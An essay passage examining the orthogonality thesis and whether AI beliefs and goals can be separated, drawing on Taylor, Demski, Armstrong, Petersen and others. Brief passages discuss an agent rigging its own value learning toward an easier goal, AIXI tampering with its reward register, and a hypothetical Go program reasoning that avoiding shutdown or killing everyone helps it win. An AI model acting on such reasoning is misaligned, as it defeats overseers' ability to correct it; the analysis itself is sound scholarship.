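The AI researcher Jessica Taylor uses a calculation like this against the strong form of the orthogonality thesis. Few people think beliefs vary independently of intelligence, because more intelligent agents tend to have more accurate beliefs. Taylor thinks that if an observer can move part of an agent's goal into its beliefs without changing anything the agent does, goals are unlikely to vary independently of intelligence either. She puts more weight on another argument, that only highly intelligent agents can come close to having consistent probabilities and utilities.

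New evidence doesn't distinguish Mira from Theo. Suppose they both hear a forecast that is three times as likely before rain as before dry weather. Mira's probability of rain rises to 3/4 and Theo's to 6/7. Taking the umbrella now has an expected value of 5.5 for Mira and 3.14 for Theo, and going without it has an expected value of 2.25 for Mira and 1.29 for Theo. Both of Theo's values are 4/7 of Mira's, so they still rank the two options the same way.

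Paying them for accurate predictions doesn't help either. Suppose the payments are set so that people who simply want money do best by reporting their true probabilities. Before the forecast, Mira reports a 50 percent chance of rain. Theo believes the chance is 67 percent, but money is worth only half as much to him if it rains, so he also does best by reporting 50 percent.

The trick works only if utility can depend on the state of the world as well as on what the person gets. Ten dollars has to be worth less to Theo on a rainy day than on a dry one. If we assume instead that money is worth the same in any weather, we can find out what people believe by offering them bets. Someone who thought rain had a 67 percent chance would pay more for a ticket that wins if it rains than someone who thought rain less likely. That assumption is reasonable for weather but less so for health, because someone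 who is dying may have little use for ten dollars.

This trick can't change how outcomes are ranked within a state, because dividing the utilities in that state by a positive number keeps them in the same order. Mira and Theo would therefore both take an umbrella if they knew it was going to rain. Similarly, if the disease program prefers fewer cases of fever in every state of the world, it will still prefer fewer cases after any such rescaling.

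Taylor points out that one could go further and give all agents the same utility function, maximising some quantity U, but different beliefs about which actions lead to a high U. The paperclip program and the disease program would then differ only in their beliefs about U. But neither program can observe U, so no evidence would change these beliefs. The two programs could agree about everything else and still act differently, as the orthogonality thesis says.

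A defender could therefore say that the thesis applies to an agent's goals together with any beliefs that further reasoning would never change. Taylor anticipates this reply and doubts that real agents divide so neatly into a part that changes with reasoning and a part that doesn't. Her doubt seems reasonable for human brains and trained networks, but it doesn't show that nobody could build an agent that divides this way.

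### Rotating beliefs and values

Mira and Theo disagree about the chance of rain, but both think rain is unrelated to whether they take an umbrella. Abram Demski's essay *Probability Is Real, and Value Is Complex* describes a stranger way of mixing probability with utility, in which even this shared belief can change. It builds on the decision theory of Richard Jeffrey and Ethan Bolker, which gives a probability $P$ and a value $V$ to every event, including the agent's own actions.

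Demski draws each event as an arrow that goes $P$ units to the right and $P \times V$ units up, so an event's value is the slope of its arrow. If two events can't both happen, adding their arrows gives the arrow for "one or the other". Rotating all the arrows together keeps their slopes in the same order, provided no arrow passes the vertical. The agent's preferences between events therefore stay the same, but the probabilities and values change.

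In Demski's example, a traveller has to go left or right without knowing which of two worlds she is in. In Left World, the left path leads to a golden city and the right path to bandits. In Right World, the right path leads to a pleasant village and the left path to a swamp. The table shows the result of rotating the picture anticlockwise by 30 degrees and rescaling the probabilities to add up to one.

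| Event | Probability before | Value before | Probability after | Value after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left World, goes left | 25% | 1 | 11% | 3.73 |
| Left World, goes right | 25% | −1 | 39% | −0.27 |
| Right World, goes left | 25% | −0.5 | 32% | 0.06 |
| Right World, goes right | 25% | 0.5 | 18% | 1.51 |
| Goes left | 50% | 0.25 | 43% | 0.97 |
| Goes right | 50% | −0.25 | 57% | 0.29 |

She prefers to go left in both versions. Before the rotation, the chance that she is in Left World does not depend on which path she chooses. Afterwards, it is about 25 percent if she goes left and 69 percent if she goes right, as though her choice were evidence about where the golden city is.

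One reader of the essay objected that the traveller already thinks the two worlds are equally likely whatever she does, and that this restricts which probabilities we can assign. Demski agreed that the result is weird and that the axioms of Leonard Savage's rival decision theory make the rotation impossible, but he thinks they are "cheating to rule it out". The objection seems right about a traveller who knows that her choice can't move a city. But it assumes we already know something about her beliefs that we can't learn from her preferences alone.

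Another reader compared the rotation with a calculation that traders make every day. Suppose investors think a market crash has a 10 percent chance, and an extra dollar would be worth twice as much to them in a crash. Ignoring interest, they will pay about 18 cents for a contract that pays one dollar if the market crashes, because 0.1 × 2 is about 18 percent of 0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 1. Traders can get the right price by pretending that a crash has an 18 percent chance and that a dollar is always worth the same. They can't tell from the price alone how much of the 18 percent comes from how likely investors think a crash is and how much comes from the extra value of a dollar in a crash.

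### Behaviour that fits opposite goals

Mira and Theo both choose the action with the highest expected utility. People often don't, and once we allow for mistakes, the same behaviour can fit opposite goals.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person as a pair of a reward function $R$, which represents what the person wants, and a planner $p$, which turns any reward function into behaviour. The planner contains all the person's skills and biases. An observer sees only the behaviour, $p(R)$. Even if the observer knows what the person would do in every situation, any reward function will fit that behaviour, given a suitable planner.

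Suppose a health officer always closes contaminated wells. The sensible explanation is that she wants people to be healthy and is good at planning. At least three others fit everything she will ever do:

- She wants people to be ill, and always chooses the worst way to achieve it.
- She wants nothing, and just happens to behave as she does.
- She wants only to take each action that she in fact takes, and is perfectly rational.

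One would hope to rule these out because they seem contrived. Solomonoff's method could favour the shorter of two programs that both fitted the data, so perhaps simplicity can favour the sensible explanation here. Armstrong and Mindermann show that it can't. To get from the sensible explanation to the one in which she wants illness, we only have to reverse the reward and make the planner reverse it back:

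$$(-p)(-R) = p(R)$$

This adds very little to the length of the description. The explanation in which she wants nothing may even be shorter than the sensible one, because it only has to contain her behaviour. A sensible explanation also has to include how much of that behaviour comes from her biases. In one experiment, for example, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they were willing to pay for things, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of a person's planner would have to include many such details. Counting running time as well as length doesn't solve the problem either.

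All four explanations predict the same behaviour forever, so watching the officer for longer could not show which are wrong, as the next digit could in Solomonoff's case. The choice between them still matters to anyone who wants to help her, because a robot that accepted the wrong one might start contaminating wells on her behalf. Without assumptions about how rational people are, whatever such a robot does, it will do at least half as badly as it could by some possible set of goals.

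People make these judgements about one another all the time and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions" about what counts as a reasonable goal or an ordinary mistake, and that a machine would need some of them too.

The problem is less serious for the agents Bostrom had in mind. A machine is intelligent in his sense only if it is good at achieving its goals, which rules out a planner that always picks the worst option. But people who want to know an AI system's goals often aren't sure how competent it is. A system that gives bad medical advice might be trying to help and failing, or it might be causing harm on purpose.

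### Whether a desire could be a kind of belief

Some philosophers who disagree with Hume think that to want something is, at least in a rational person, to believe that it is good. In two papers called "Desire as Belief" (1988 and 1996), the philosopher David Lewis turned this idea into an equation and argued that it leads to a contradiction. In the notation of Hájek and Pettit (2004), in *Desire Beyond Belief*, it is

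$$V(A) = C(\text{Å})$$

Here $V(A)$ is how much someone desires that $A$ be true, on a scale from 0 to 1, and $C(\text{Å})$ is how strongly she believes the proposition Å, "$A$ is good". If the equation held for every rational agent, a rational agent that learned the truth about what is good would acquire matching desires.

Lewis thought the equation must continue to hold as someone learns more. He also assumed that learning that $A$ is true shouldn't change how much she desires it. Suppose the officer is unsure whether the town will close the well ($A$) and whether closing it would be good (Å). She gives each a probability of 1/2 and thinks they are independent, so each of the four combinations has a probability of 1/4. Then someone she trusts tells her that at least one of the two is true. This rules out the combination in which both are false and leaves three with a probability of 1/3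 each. Å is true in two of them, so both her belief in Å and her desire for $A$ should now be 2/3.

Next she learns that the town will close the well. Two combinations remain, and Å is true in only one of them. Her belief in Å falls to 1/2, so by the equation her desire also falls to 1/2. But she has learned only that $A$ is true, which wasn't supposed to affect her desire. Lewis concluded that the equation was wrong.

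Bradley and List (2009), in *Desire-as-belief revisited*, reply that the first thing she heard, "at least one of these is true", mixes a fact about the town with a claim about value. They describe a possible world as a combination of a factual state and an evaluative state, and set its probability to the product of the two states' probabilities. Purely factual information then never changes beliefs about value, and Lewis's contradiction doesn't arise. If someone's beliefs do link facts with values, Bradley and List don't find it surprising that learning a fact changes what she wants.

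Their example is someone who wants to be a good athlete and hopes that the true standard of athleticism rewards what they are good at. A strong high jumper would prefer the standard to favour jumping rather than sprinting, but might prefer the opposite after learning that they will do well in the 100 metres.

Bradley and List's separation of facts from values removes the contradiction, but it makes beliefs about value behave much like Humean desires. Two agents that started with different beliefs about which outcomes are good could agree on every fact about wells, fever and steel wire, and those facts would not bring their beliefs about value any closer.

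*Desire, Expectation and Invariance* (2015) points out that Lewis's assumption also contradicts Jeffrey's decision theory, which Lewis was using. In that theory, the value of an event is roughly how welcome the news of it would be, and the average value of all the possibilities, weighted by probability, stays at zero. If closing the well and leaving it open are equally likely and their values differ by 20, the values are 10 and −10. If closing it becomes 90 percent likely, they are 2 and −18. The officer values the closure less only because she already expects it.

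The same paper rejects the simple equation for other reasons, but defends a version in which desire matches the expected amount of goodness. *Counterfactual desire as belief* (Williams 2010) argues that switching to causal decision theory, which evaluates actions by what they would cause, does not easily avoid Lewis's result.

Hájek and Pettit keep the equation but let the meaning of "good" depend on the speaker. If "closing the well is good" means "I approve of closing the well", then the proposition it expresses can change when the speaker's beliefs change, and Lewis's proof no longer works. Lewis had foreseen this reply and thought it too easy, since one can nearly always find some proposition with the right probability. Their view also makes disagreement puzzling, because if the officer says that closing the well is good and the mayor says it isn't, each is reporting their own attitude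 and both may be right. Hájek and Pettit answer that people who assume their minds work alike can treat a difference in approval as a sign that one of them has gone wrong. That answer wouldn't help much with a paperclip maximizer, which has no reason to think its mind works like ours.

They also note that in Jeffrey's theory several pairs of belief and value functions can describe the same agent equally well, and that the equation may hold for one pair and fail for another. Demski's rotation produces such pairs, so whether someone's desires equal her beliefs about the good depends partly on which pair we use to describe her.

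Even if some version of the equation is right, it is a requirement on rational agents, and *Desire, Expectation and Invariance* points out that many Humeans could accept it. The paperclip program might violate this requirement, like Parfit's man who doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays, and still be very good at making paperclips.

### Goals written as probabilities

Some researchers deliberately use one kind of mathematics for beliefs and goals. In active inference, a theory that the neuroscientist Karl Friston and others developed to explain brains and behaviour, an agent has no separate reward. Its goal is a probability distribution, $P^*$, that gives high probability to the states it prefers. It predicts which states each plan would lead to, written $Q$, and tries to make its predictions match its preferences. The mismatch is called risk:

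$$\text{risk} = \sum_s Q(s)\,\ln\frac{Q(s)}{P^*(s)}$$

The full theory also favours plans that would teach the agent something about its environment. Suppose the two plans, closing the well and leaving it open, are equally informative, so only risk matters. The agent predicts that the town has an 80 percent chance of staying healthy if the well is closed and a 30 percent chance if it stays open.

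| Plan | Risk if $P^*$ is 90% healthy | Risk if $P^*$ is 10% healthy |
|---|---|---|
| Close the well | 0.04 | 1.36 |
| Leave it open | 1.03 | 0.15 |

An agent with the first $P^*$ closes the well, and an agent with the second leaves it open. Both agents make the same predictions and use the same equations, so the designer can choose the goal as freely as Hutter could choose AIXI's reward. Torresan, Kanai and Baltieri (2025) write in *Prior preferences in active inference agents* that the preference distribution "needs to be specified in advance", because these agents generally can't learn what they should do.

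Although $P^*$ is a probability distribution, the agent treats it like a desire rather than a belief when observations don't match it. If the agent sees more fever than it predicted, it changes $Q$, but if it sees more fever than it prefers, it leaves $P^*$ alone and tries to reduce the fever.

Using probabilities does affect what kind of goal the agent has. Sajid, Ball and colleagues (2019) write in *Active inference* that a reward function can be read as the logarithm of a preference distribution and vice versa, but that matching a distribution isn't the same as maximising reward. Suppose a third plan would guarantee a healthy town. For the agent that prefers a 90 percent chance of health, this plan's risk is about 0.11, worse than the 0.04 for closing the well. On risk alone, the agent would close the well, choosing an 80 percent chance of health over certainty. A designer who wants the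 town to be as healthy as possible has to set the probability of health in $P^*$ very close to 100 percent.

Torresan and colleagues tested how the form of a goal affects learning. Their agents had to cross a grid of nine squares from one corner to the opposite one. All used the same method of inference, but some preferred a single square and others had preferences spread over several. Some also had an intermediate goal for each step. The ten agents with intermediate goals and a single preferred square at each step all succeeded in every attempt from the eighth onwards. Agents without intermediate goals failed more often, but they discovered all six shortest routes and learned more about how the grid worked. The agents' goals therefore affected what they came to believe, even though the researchers had written each agent's goal as a separate item.

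The separation is less clear when active inference agents learn their preferences, as they can also do. Sajid and colleagues let an agent learn to prefer the outcomes it found achievable. In a simple game about crossing a frozen lake, such an agent may settle into a routine that earns little or none of the game's reward. Its preferences, like its beliefs, depend on its history, and different early experience might have led it to prefer something else. It would be hard to tell from watching the agent which of its habits reflect a goal and which reflect an expectation.

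Friston's approach also has the ambiguity that Taylor described. *What is value* cites a theorem that any admissible way of making decisions, meaning one that no alternative matches in every case and beats in some, is optimal for some pair of prior beliefs and costs. The paper notes that there may be more than one such pair.

### What looking inside could settle

A system's code or internal activity might separate its beliefs from its goals, even if its behaviour doesn't. Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate this with a poker game between Alice and Bob. Alice has a full house, which loses only if Bob holds the two remaining tens. That is unlikely, but he has been betting very confidently. Instead of folding, she calls, which means matching his bet and comparing cards.

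Alice may want money and think, based on the cards, that she will probably win. Or she may be attracted to Bob, want to flatter him by letting him win, and think, based on his confidence, that he will. Her code could show which is true. One version estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if that chance is above one half. The other estimates her chance from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below one half.

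But this works only if the variables mean what their names suggest. A programmer could rename the variables in the code for losing on purpose to match those in the code for winning money, and the program would still try to lose. To find out what a variable means, a researcher has to see what changes it and what it changes. If a number goes up when Alice gets better cards, goes down when Bob's cards look stronger, and matches how often she wins, it is reasonable to call it her estimate of winning. Anthropic's researchers used a similar method when they replaced Claude 3.5 Haiku's internal representation of Texas with that of California.

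The same approach might distinguish Mira from Theo. If it rains on about half of the days when they have this much evidence, Mira's 50 percent is a good forecast and Theo's 67 percent is too high. That is a reason to think Theo's number combines the chance of rain with how much rain matters. This reasoning assumes that beliefs should match frequencies, which is a much weaker assumption than any about what people ought to want.

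Some systems don't store separate beliefs and goals for a researcher to find. Q-learning, a common form of reinforcement learning, learns how much reward to expect from each action by trying it. A Q-learning agent with Mira's experiences would store only the numbers 5 and 4.5. Her probabilities and utilities both contributed to those numbers, but the agent stores neither, and many other combinations of probabilities and utilities would produce the same numbers.

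This matters in practice when something changes. If Mira's umbrella gets heavier and is worth one unit less to her in any weather, she can immediately work out that it is now worth 4 and leave it at home. The Q-learning agent has to carry the heavier umbrella a few times before its behavior changes. A designer can give Mira a new goal by changing her utilities, but has to retrain the Q-learning agent.

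Bostrom's claim can be true even if there is no single way to separate beliefs from goals, because a designer can build an agent that keeps its goal separate. It is harder to defend the stronger claim that every intelligent system has a goal that someone could replace without changing anything else. In a system like the Q-learning agent, there may be no fact about what changing only the goal would mean.

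Goals and beliefs may not be fully separate even in an agent that has a separate component for goals. Petersen (2020), in *Machines learning values*, discusses agents in which one part estimates the state of the world and another scores that state against a goal. The world has too much detail to track, so the estimating part has to learn which details matter, and that depends on the goal. Petersen worries that it might learn categories that make the goal seem closer to being met than it is, as in wishful thinking.

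He also thinks there is no sharp boundary between representations of how things are and representations of what to do. "Gather the purple berries" is an instruction to an animal's legs and hands, but it is also a hypothesis about how to stay fed, which the animal can drop if the berries make it ill. Someone who found that representation in the animal's brain could not say whether it was a belief or a goal without knowing what the berries were for.

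## Agents that must work out what their goal means

If a goal can be partly a hypothesis, evidence might change it. Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, uses this idea to argue that a superintelligent machine might reason its way to ethical behaviour even if its makers only wanted paperclips. He starts from claims that Bostrom accepts but tries to reach a more hopeful conclusion. His is probably the best argument that a machine will end up with a better goal if it investigates its goal as a scientist investigates a question.

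### What counts as a paperclip

The paperclip program scores plans by the number of paperclips in existence, so someone has to write the code that counts them. Petersen asks whether the count should include staples, clips too flimsy to use, clips in a computer simulation, or clips 20 nanometres long, about a five-thousandth of the thickness of a sheet of paper. He also asks whether something is still a paperclip if nobody could ever use it because the machine has turned all the paper and people into paperclips. If a paperclip has to have some chance of being useful, a machine whose goal is to maximise the number of paperclips would be much less dangerous.

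Programmers could answer only some of these questions in advance. Showing the machine a paperclip and asking for more things like it doesn't help much, because the machine would have to know which similarities matter. Bostrom thinks it is hopeless to write out a goal like human happiness in code, and Petersen points out that all of Bostrom's proposals for giving a machine such a goal involve learning.

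This seems right about what designers would need to do to get what they want, but a machine whose designers skipped this work wouldn't necessarily have a vague goal. Suppose they write a crude paperclip counter that accepts any piece of steel of roughly the right shape, whatever its size. The counter doesn't capture what they meant by "paperclip", but it gives the machine a definite goal that nobody intended. The machine has no reason to check whether tiny clips really count. It will investigate what its goal means only if its designers build it to do so.

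### Dewey's value learners

Dewey (2011), in *Learning What to Value*, proposed a machine that does investigate. He was worried that agents trained by reward would pursue the reward itself, as AIXI might by editing the health register. His "value learner" considers many possible utility functions and gives each a probability of being the right one. In the version that Petersen discusses, it rates a possible future $w$ by averaging over them:

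$$\hat U(w) = \sum_{U} U(w)\,P(U \text{ is right} \mid w)$$

Suppose a program can use a reel of wire to make either 1,000 ordinary clips or a million tiny ones. It assigns a 97 percent probability to the strict function, which counts only clips that can hold paper, and 3 percent to the loose function, which counts every clip.

| Plan | Strict function | Loose function | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
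| Ordinary clips | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Tiny clips | 0 | 1,000,000 | 30,000 |

The program would make the tiny clips, although by its own estimate they are almost certainly worthless. Its designers could avoid this by rescaling each function so that its best available plan scores 1. The ordinary clips would then score about 0.97 and the tiny ones 0.03. But no fact about paperclips shows which scale is correct, so the designers have to choose.

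They also have to tell the program what counts as evidence about the right utility function. Suppose it starts with equal confidence in the two functions and its owner complains about some tiny clips. If it assumes that the owner had a 90 percent chance of complaining if the strict function is right and a 10 percent chance otherwise, its confidence in the strict function rises to 90 percent. If it assumes that a complaint was equally likely either way, its confidence stays at 50 percent. Petersen, following Bostrom, calls the standard for judging utility functions a "value criterion", and admits that nobody knows how to write a detailed one.

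A value learner also has to consider what it will later believe about its goal. The essay *value learners and wireheading* gives the example of a drone delivering a sandwich, which has to judge each action by the utility function it will have afterwards. This can go wrong if the agent simply adopts whatever answer it gets about its goal. For example, the paperclip program might be able to ask either an engineer, who will tell it that clips must hold paper, or a salesman, who will tell it that anything clip-shaped counts. It would then expect a much higher score from asking the salesman.

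*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike et al., 2020) calls a learning process "unriggable" if the agent can't steer it towards an easier goal in this way. One remedy is to have the program treat both answers as evidence about something already settled, such as what its owner meant. If it already knows what the salesman will say, hearing him say it shouldn't change its conclusion. The learning process must be designed carefully, because a value learner already has values, and these affect how willing it is to learn new ones (Armstrong, 2015, *Motivated Value Selection*).

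### Learning a final goal without a further goal

Petersen thinks there is a deeper puzzle, which he calls Hume's dilemma. Suppose a machine stops counting tiny clips toward its goal. If it had a reason to stop, the old goal must have failed to meet some standard, and that standard was the machine's real final goal. If it had no reason, the change was arbitrary and the machine hasn't learned anything. Either way, it seems no agent can learn a final goal. In Dewey's design, the value criterion looks like the real final goal. Bostrom accepts this and says that a value learner changes only its beliefs about what its goal is.

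People do seem to learn final goals, however. When Ebenezer Scrooge comes to prefer good cheer to money, readers think he has improved as well as changed. Even if he always wanted to be happy and has only found a better way to achieve it, working out what would make him happy is hard to separate from working out what he ultimately wants. Aristotle thought that calling happiness the chief good was a platitude until someone explained what happiness was. Philosophers known as specificationists hold that some practical reasoning consists of making vague aims more definite. For instance, someone who wants to be a good friend might have to decide whether that includes telling people things they don't want to hear.

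According to Petersen, coherence guides this process. Coherence is how well an agent's beliefs, aims and plans fit together when all of them can be revised. He thinks it gives enough guidance to direct reasoning but is too formal to be a goal itself. If so, an agent can learn a final goal without another final goal to guide the learning. He regards Dewey's value learner as a coherence reasoner, because it uses its beliefs to work out its goals and its goals to decide what to find out.

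Suppose the paperclip program accepts three claims that can't all be true: tiny clips count as paperclips, anything that counts can hold paper, and tiny clips can't hold paper. It gives them weights of 3, 6 and 10, according to how strongly the rest of what it accepts supports them. Dropping the first claim loses the least weight, so the program goes back to making ordinary clips. But if the second claim had a weight of only 2, the program would drop that instead and make clips too small to see. Both results are coherent. Harman's point about contradictory beliefs applies here too, since the conflict shows that the program must give up a claim but not which one.

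In *Machines learning values*, Petersen describes a similar problem that the decision theorist Howard Raiffa faced when Harvard offered him a job and he already had one at Columbia. Raiffa and his wife scored the two universities on ten objectives. Petersen makes up scores for three of them:

| University | Research | Comfort | Culture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harvard | 7 | 8 | 4 |
| Columbia | 5 | 6 | 9 |

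Harvard wins by 6.7 to 6.1 with weights of 50, 30 and 20 percent, but Columbia wins by 6.9 to 6.1 with weights of 30, 30 and 40 percent. Petersen doesn't think the choice of weights is arbitrary, because some combinations would be better for the Raiffas than others. That is plausible because the Raiffas already care about how their lives go. A machine that didn't care about anything similar would have to get its weights from somewhere else.

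Petersen accepts in the same paper that an agent can't seek "pure" coherence, since it needs some aims to start with. He also writes that one could call maximal coherence such an agent's fixed final goal. This seems to partly weaken his answer to Hume's dilemma, though that matters less if coherence alone determines so little.

### A coherent Caligula

Some philosophers think that being coherent is enough to make an agent ethical. Christine Korsgaard, building on Immanuel Kant, argues that people can step back from any desire and ask whether it gives them a reason to act. She thinks they can answer consistently only if they value their own humanity, which is roughly their ability to choose their own ends. In her view, this also commits them to valuing the humanity of others. If she is right, and if a machine must be a coherent agent to be intelligent, every superintelligence will be ethical.

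In *Morality as consistency in living*, Gibbard (1999) replied to Korsgaard by raising the possibility of a thoroughly coherent Caligula, named after the cruel Roman emperor, who wants there to be as much suffering as possible. Korsgaard could say that even Caligula has to treat his own choices as worth carrying out, and so has to respect other people's choices. But Caligula may think his choices are worth carrying out only because they lead to suffering, and then he has no reason to respect a choice that would reduce it. Asking how he would like to be a victim won't help either if he is willing to suffer too.

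*Korsgaard's Constitutivism and the Possibility of Bad Action* (Pauer-Studer, 2017) discusses another problem for Korsgaard. If obeying the moral law is part of what makes someone an agent, it is hard to explain how anyone can act badly, as opposed to failing to act at all. For a machine, the answer might not matter much, because one that destroyed a city to make paperclips would do the same harm whether or not its behavior counted as action.

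Petersen thinks Korsgaard's view is too controversial to rely on. He uses a more modest idea, that a coherent agent's goals have to fit together over time.

### Future-Tuesday indifference

He illustrates this with Parfit's man who doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays. As Parfit describes him, the man does care about his pain once Tuesday arrives. The philosopher Sharon Street imagines how this would play out for a woman she calls Hortense, who books a painful operation for next Tuesday to save a little money on anaesthetic. Hortense knows that she will be horrified on the day and will try to cancel, so she might hire thugs to drag her to the hospital. Her plan has to work even though she will remember every detail of it when she tries to escape.

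Petersen thinks Hortense is better described as someone who changes her final goals twice a week. By Bostrom's own standards this is poor instrumental reasoning, because agents normally have reason to keep their goals. Petersen concludes that a coherent agent has to be able to expect its future selves to cooperate with it.

That rules out Hortense, but a strange preference need not cause this kind of conflict. Street also imagined a man whose psychology changes every seven days, so that on Tuesdays he feels pain but, like a Buddhist monk, isn't troubled by it. He therefore has no reason to fight his earlier plans. Chappell (2009), in *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference*, objects that this man is avoiding distress, which is ordinary, and doesn't really care what day it is. Even in a dungeon with no calendar, he could notice that pain had stopped bothering him and work out that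 it was Tuesday.

Chappell thinks the real test is a man who would experience pain the same way all week, but whose preferences treat Tuesday's pain differently just because it falls on a Tuesday. This man would choose intense suffering on Tuesday over moderate suffering on Wednesday, even if he were going to be tricked on Tuesday into thinking it was Wednesday and so would suffer as on any other day. Chappell finds this preference just as irrational. But if the man has it every day of the week, his preferences don't conflict over time, and his plans can be perfectly coherent. The same is true of a machine that always wants paperclips. Coherence over time rules out goals that keep changing, but it still allows many bad goals.

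### From future selves to everyone

Unlike a person, a program can copy itself, split in two or write a replacement. Bostrom suggests that it might therefore make sense to identify such agents by their goals, as "teleological threads", instead of by their bodies or memories. If a program plans to make paperclips next year, the plan works equally well whether the same program, a copy or a descendant makes them. Petersen calls all three the program's successors.

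He then applies the idea to the program's predecessors. Its designers aimed it at their goals, just as it aims its successors at its own, so they are part of the same thread. He concludes that learning what the designers wanted is at least highly relevant to learning the program's own goal, and may be the same thing. The program can work out why people want paperclips and when they would rather not have any more, so it will settle on making useful ones.

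A designer might have a terrible goal, such as turning everyone into paperclips. Petersen replies that the designer has predecessors too, and that the program won't find a sharp line between her goals and those of other people. It will have to look for coherence among everyone's goals. He thinks this is plausibly the same thing as ethical reasoning, which a superintelligence would be exceptionally good at.

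The most doubtful step in the argument is the one from successors to predecessors. The program has a reason to care about its successors, because they will either make paperclips or fail to. It has no such reason to care what its designers intended unless its goal refers to their intentions. People are in a similar position. Natural selection shaped them to reproduce, but those who learn this don't usually decide to have as many children as possible. Petersen himself says in *Machines learning values* that reproduction isn't people's one true final goal.

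He could answer that people already have many other desires, whereas a machine whose goal is still unsettled has nothing better to consult than its makers' intentions. This is a good answer if the machine's value criterion refers to those intentions. Bostrom gives the example of a machine that must promote whatever values someone has described in a sealed envelope. Such a machine would have good reason to learn about the person who wrote them. But designers could also use a different criterion, such as how most people online use the word "paperclip", and then their own intentions would matter only as evidence of that usage.

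A program that gives weight to its designers' goals also need not give equal weight to everyone else's. Even if there is no sharp line between designers and other people, it could give the designers' goals full weight, their friends' goals half as much and strangers' goals almost none, just as a painter can prefer red to yellow although one shades into the other. Petersen's argument requires the program to give everyone's goals roughly equal weight, but this impartiality is a moral principle that coherence doesn't provide. The program would also have to decide whether to include animals and other programs, and whether to count a million copies of itself separately.

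### Simple goals and Petersen's estimate

Petersen admits that this applies only to machines whose goals are complex enough to need learning. He is tempted to think that no superintelligence could have a simple goal, perhaps because an agent's goal depends partly on the means it could use to pursue it. But he grants that engineers could perhaps specify a paperclip exactly, by its alloy, shape and range of sizes, and that maximising the number of such paperclips might be enough of a goal for a superintelligence. In that case, he writes, "we would still be in serious trouble."

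He estimates a 30 percent chance that superintelligences will automatically be ethical. An argument with many likely steps can easily end up with a figure like this. Six independent steps with an 82 percent chance each would all be true about 30 percent of the time. The step to the designers' goals and the step from there to everyone's goals both seem much less likely than 82 percent, so 30 percent looks too high, at least for machines whose designers haven't told them to care what people want.

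By 2020, Petersen was calling his earlier argument cold comfort. He proposed that designers build a complex goal out of many simple ones. A machine rewarded only for seeing smiles might cover the world in tiny smiling faces, as Yudkowsky had warned. If it were also rewarded for laughter, contented sighs, people's own reports of happiness and certain brain scan results, it might have to work out what these have in common. Petersen worried about finding the right combination, because people might not survive their first mistake. The machine would still learn its goal by coherence reasoning, but whether that goal was good would depend on which rewards people had chosen.

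### Goals that name something to discover

Inquiry can also make goals converge more directly. Suppose two machines both have the goal of doing whatever is good. One starts out believing that preventing disease is good, and the other believes that making paperclips is. If investigation can reveal what is good, as it can reveal the boiling point of a liquid, both machines should correct their mistakes and end up doing the same things. This doesn't conflict with the orthogonality thesis, because neither machine has changed its final goal.

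More ordinary goals can work in the same way. A program that has to keep a town healthy might begin by counting fevers, then learn that loneliness also harms people's health and start trying to reduce that too. Its way of reasoning affects what it pursues. A program whose code defines health as a low number of fevers would treat the research on loneliness as irrelevant.

But in both cases the machines already had the goal of promoting what they were investigating. A paperclip maximizer could study the same evidence, reach the same conclusions about goodness and go on making paperclips. It could also read the contents of Bostrom's envelope without adopting the goal of promoting them. Inquiry can make two agents' goals converge if someone has first given them the same question and a reason to act on the answer.

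The answer also has to be independent of the inquiry. Some people who don't believe in objective moral facts say the right values are whichever ones a person would end up with after enough reflection. *Why should ethical anti-realists do ethics?* objects that an inquiry like this seems to have no constraints. It could drift towards maximising bricks, and if it continued that way, maximising bricks would become the right answer. Two machines that defined goodness this way could reflect without mistakes and still end up with different goals.

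### Whether a creative mind must be free to reject its goals

Deutsch thinks that knowledge grows by guesswork and criticism, and that a program able to create new explanations of anything has to be free to question all its ideas, including its ideas about what to want. Siskin's *Knowledge Creation and its Risks* lists the points of a talk in which Deutsch called artificial general intelligences (AGIs) people and described trying to shackle an AGI's thinking as slavery. Deutsch also said that, as a computer program, AI is the opposite of AGI. Presumably he meant that an ordinary AI program succeeds by meeting an objective someone has set for it, while a person can decide that the objective is a bad one.

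Deutsch's argument has some merit. Scientists sometimes make progress by deciding that everyone has been working on the wrong problem, and a program that couldn't give up any aim might spend forever on an impossible one. But the aims given up in such cases are usually instrumental. A paperclip maximizer could abandon a hopeless line of research into steel because it wasn't leading to more paperclips. To show that a creative mind can't have a fixed final goal, Deutsch would need to explain why being unable to give up the goal of making paperclips would stop the maximizer from having new ideas about steel.

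AlphaEvolve found its method for multiplying matrices while optimizing a score that people had fixed in advance. Deutsch might say this isn't creativity in his sense, because a program that can't reject its objective isn't a creative mind. But then his claim would be true by definition, and we could no longer learn from it what a machine with a fixed goal could invent.

Even a mind that was free to criticise its goals would need to find something wrong with them before it changed them. If wanting paperclips didn't conflict with anything else it accepted, it might examine the goal and keep it. Deutsch believes that there are objective moral truths and that criticism can bring people closer to them, which would give free minds a reason to converge. Without such truths, they might just as easily diverge.

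### Two meanings of "intelligence"

In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, Müller and Cannon (2021) also start from the observation that people can reflect on their goals, and use it against the argument that AI could cause human extinction. The argument's two premises are the orthogonality thesis and the claim that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. They think both premises are true, but only if "intelligence" means something different in each.

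When people imagine a machine escaping control, they imagine one with general intelligence, which is like human intelligence but greater. The orthogonality thesis is about instrumental intelligence, or skill at achieving whatever goal one has. A chess program has a great deal of instrumental intelligence but poses no threat, because it deals only with the chessboard. Müller and Cannon doubt that the thesis holds for an agent with general intelligence, because such an agent should be able to reflect on its goals and revise them, as people do.

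To become dangerous, a game-playing AI would have to start thinking about its power supply or its opponent's weaknesses, which Müller and Cannon call moving to a wider "frame". They compare a foot soldier, who looks for good ways to follow his orders, with a general, who has to keep working out what the problem is and may give up a battle to win the war. They don't see why a machine that could widen its frame this far would stop before asking whether its goal was worth pursuing.

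Müller and Cannon imagine a vastly improved version of AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program. On the usual account, it could realise that it can't win if someone turns it off, or that killing everyone would improve its chances. But it supposedly couldn't realise that keeping a promise is better than breaking one, or that some things are more important than winning at Go. They find this division arbitrary.

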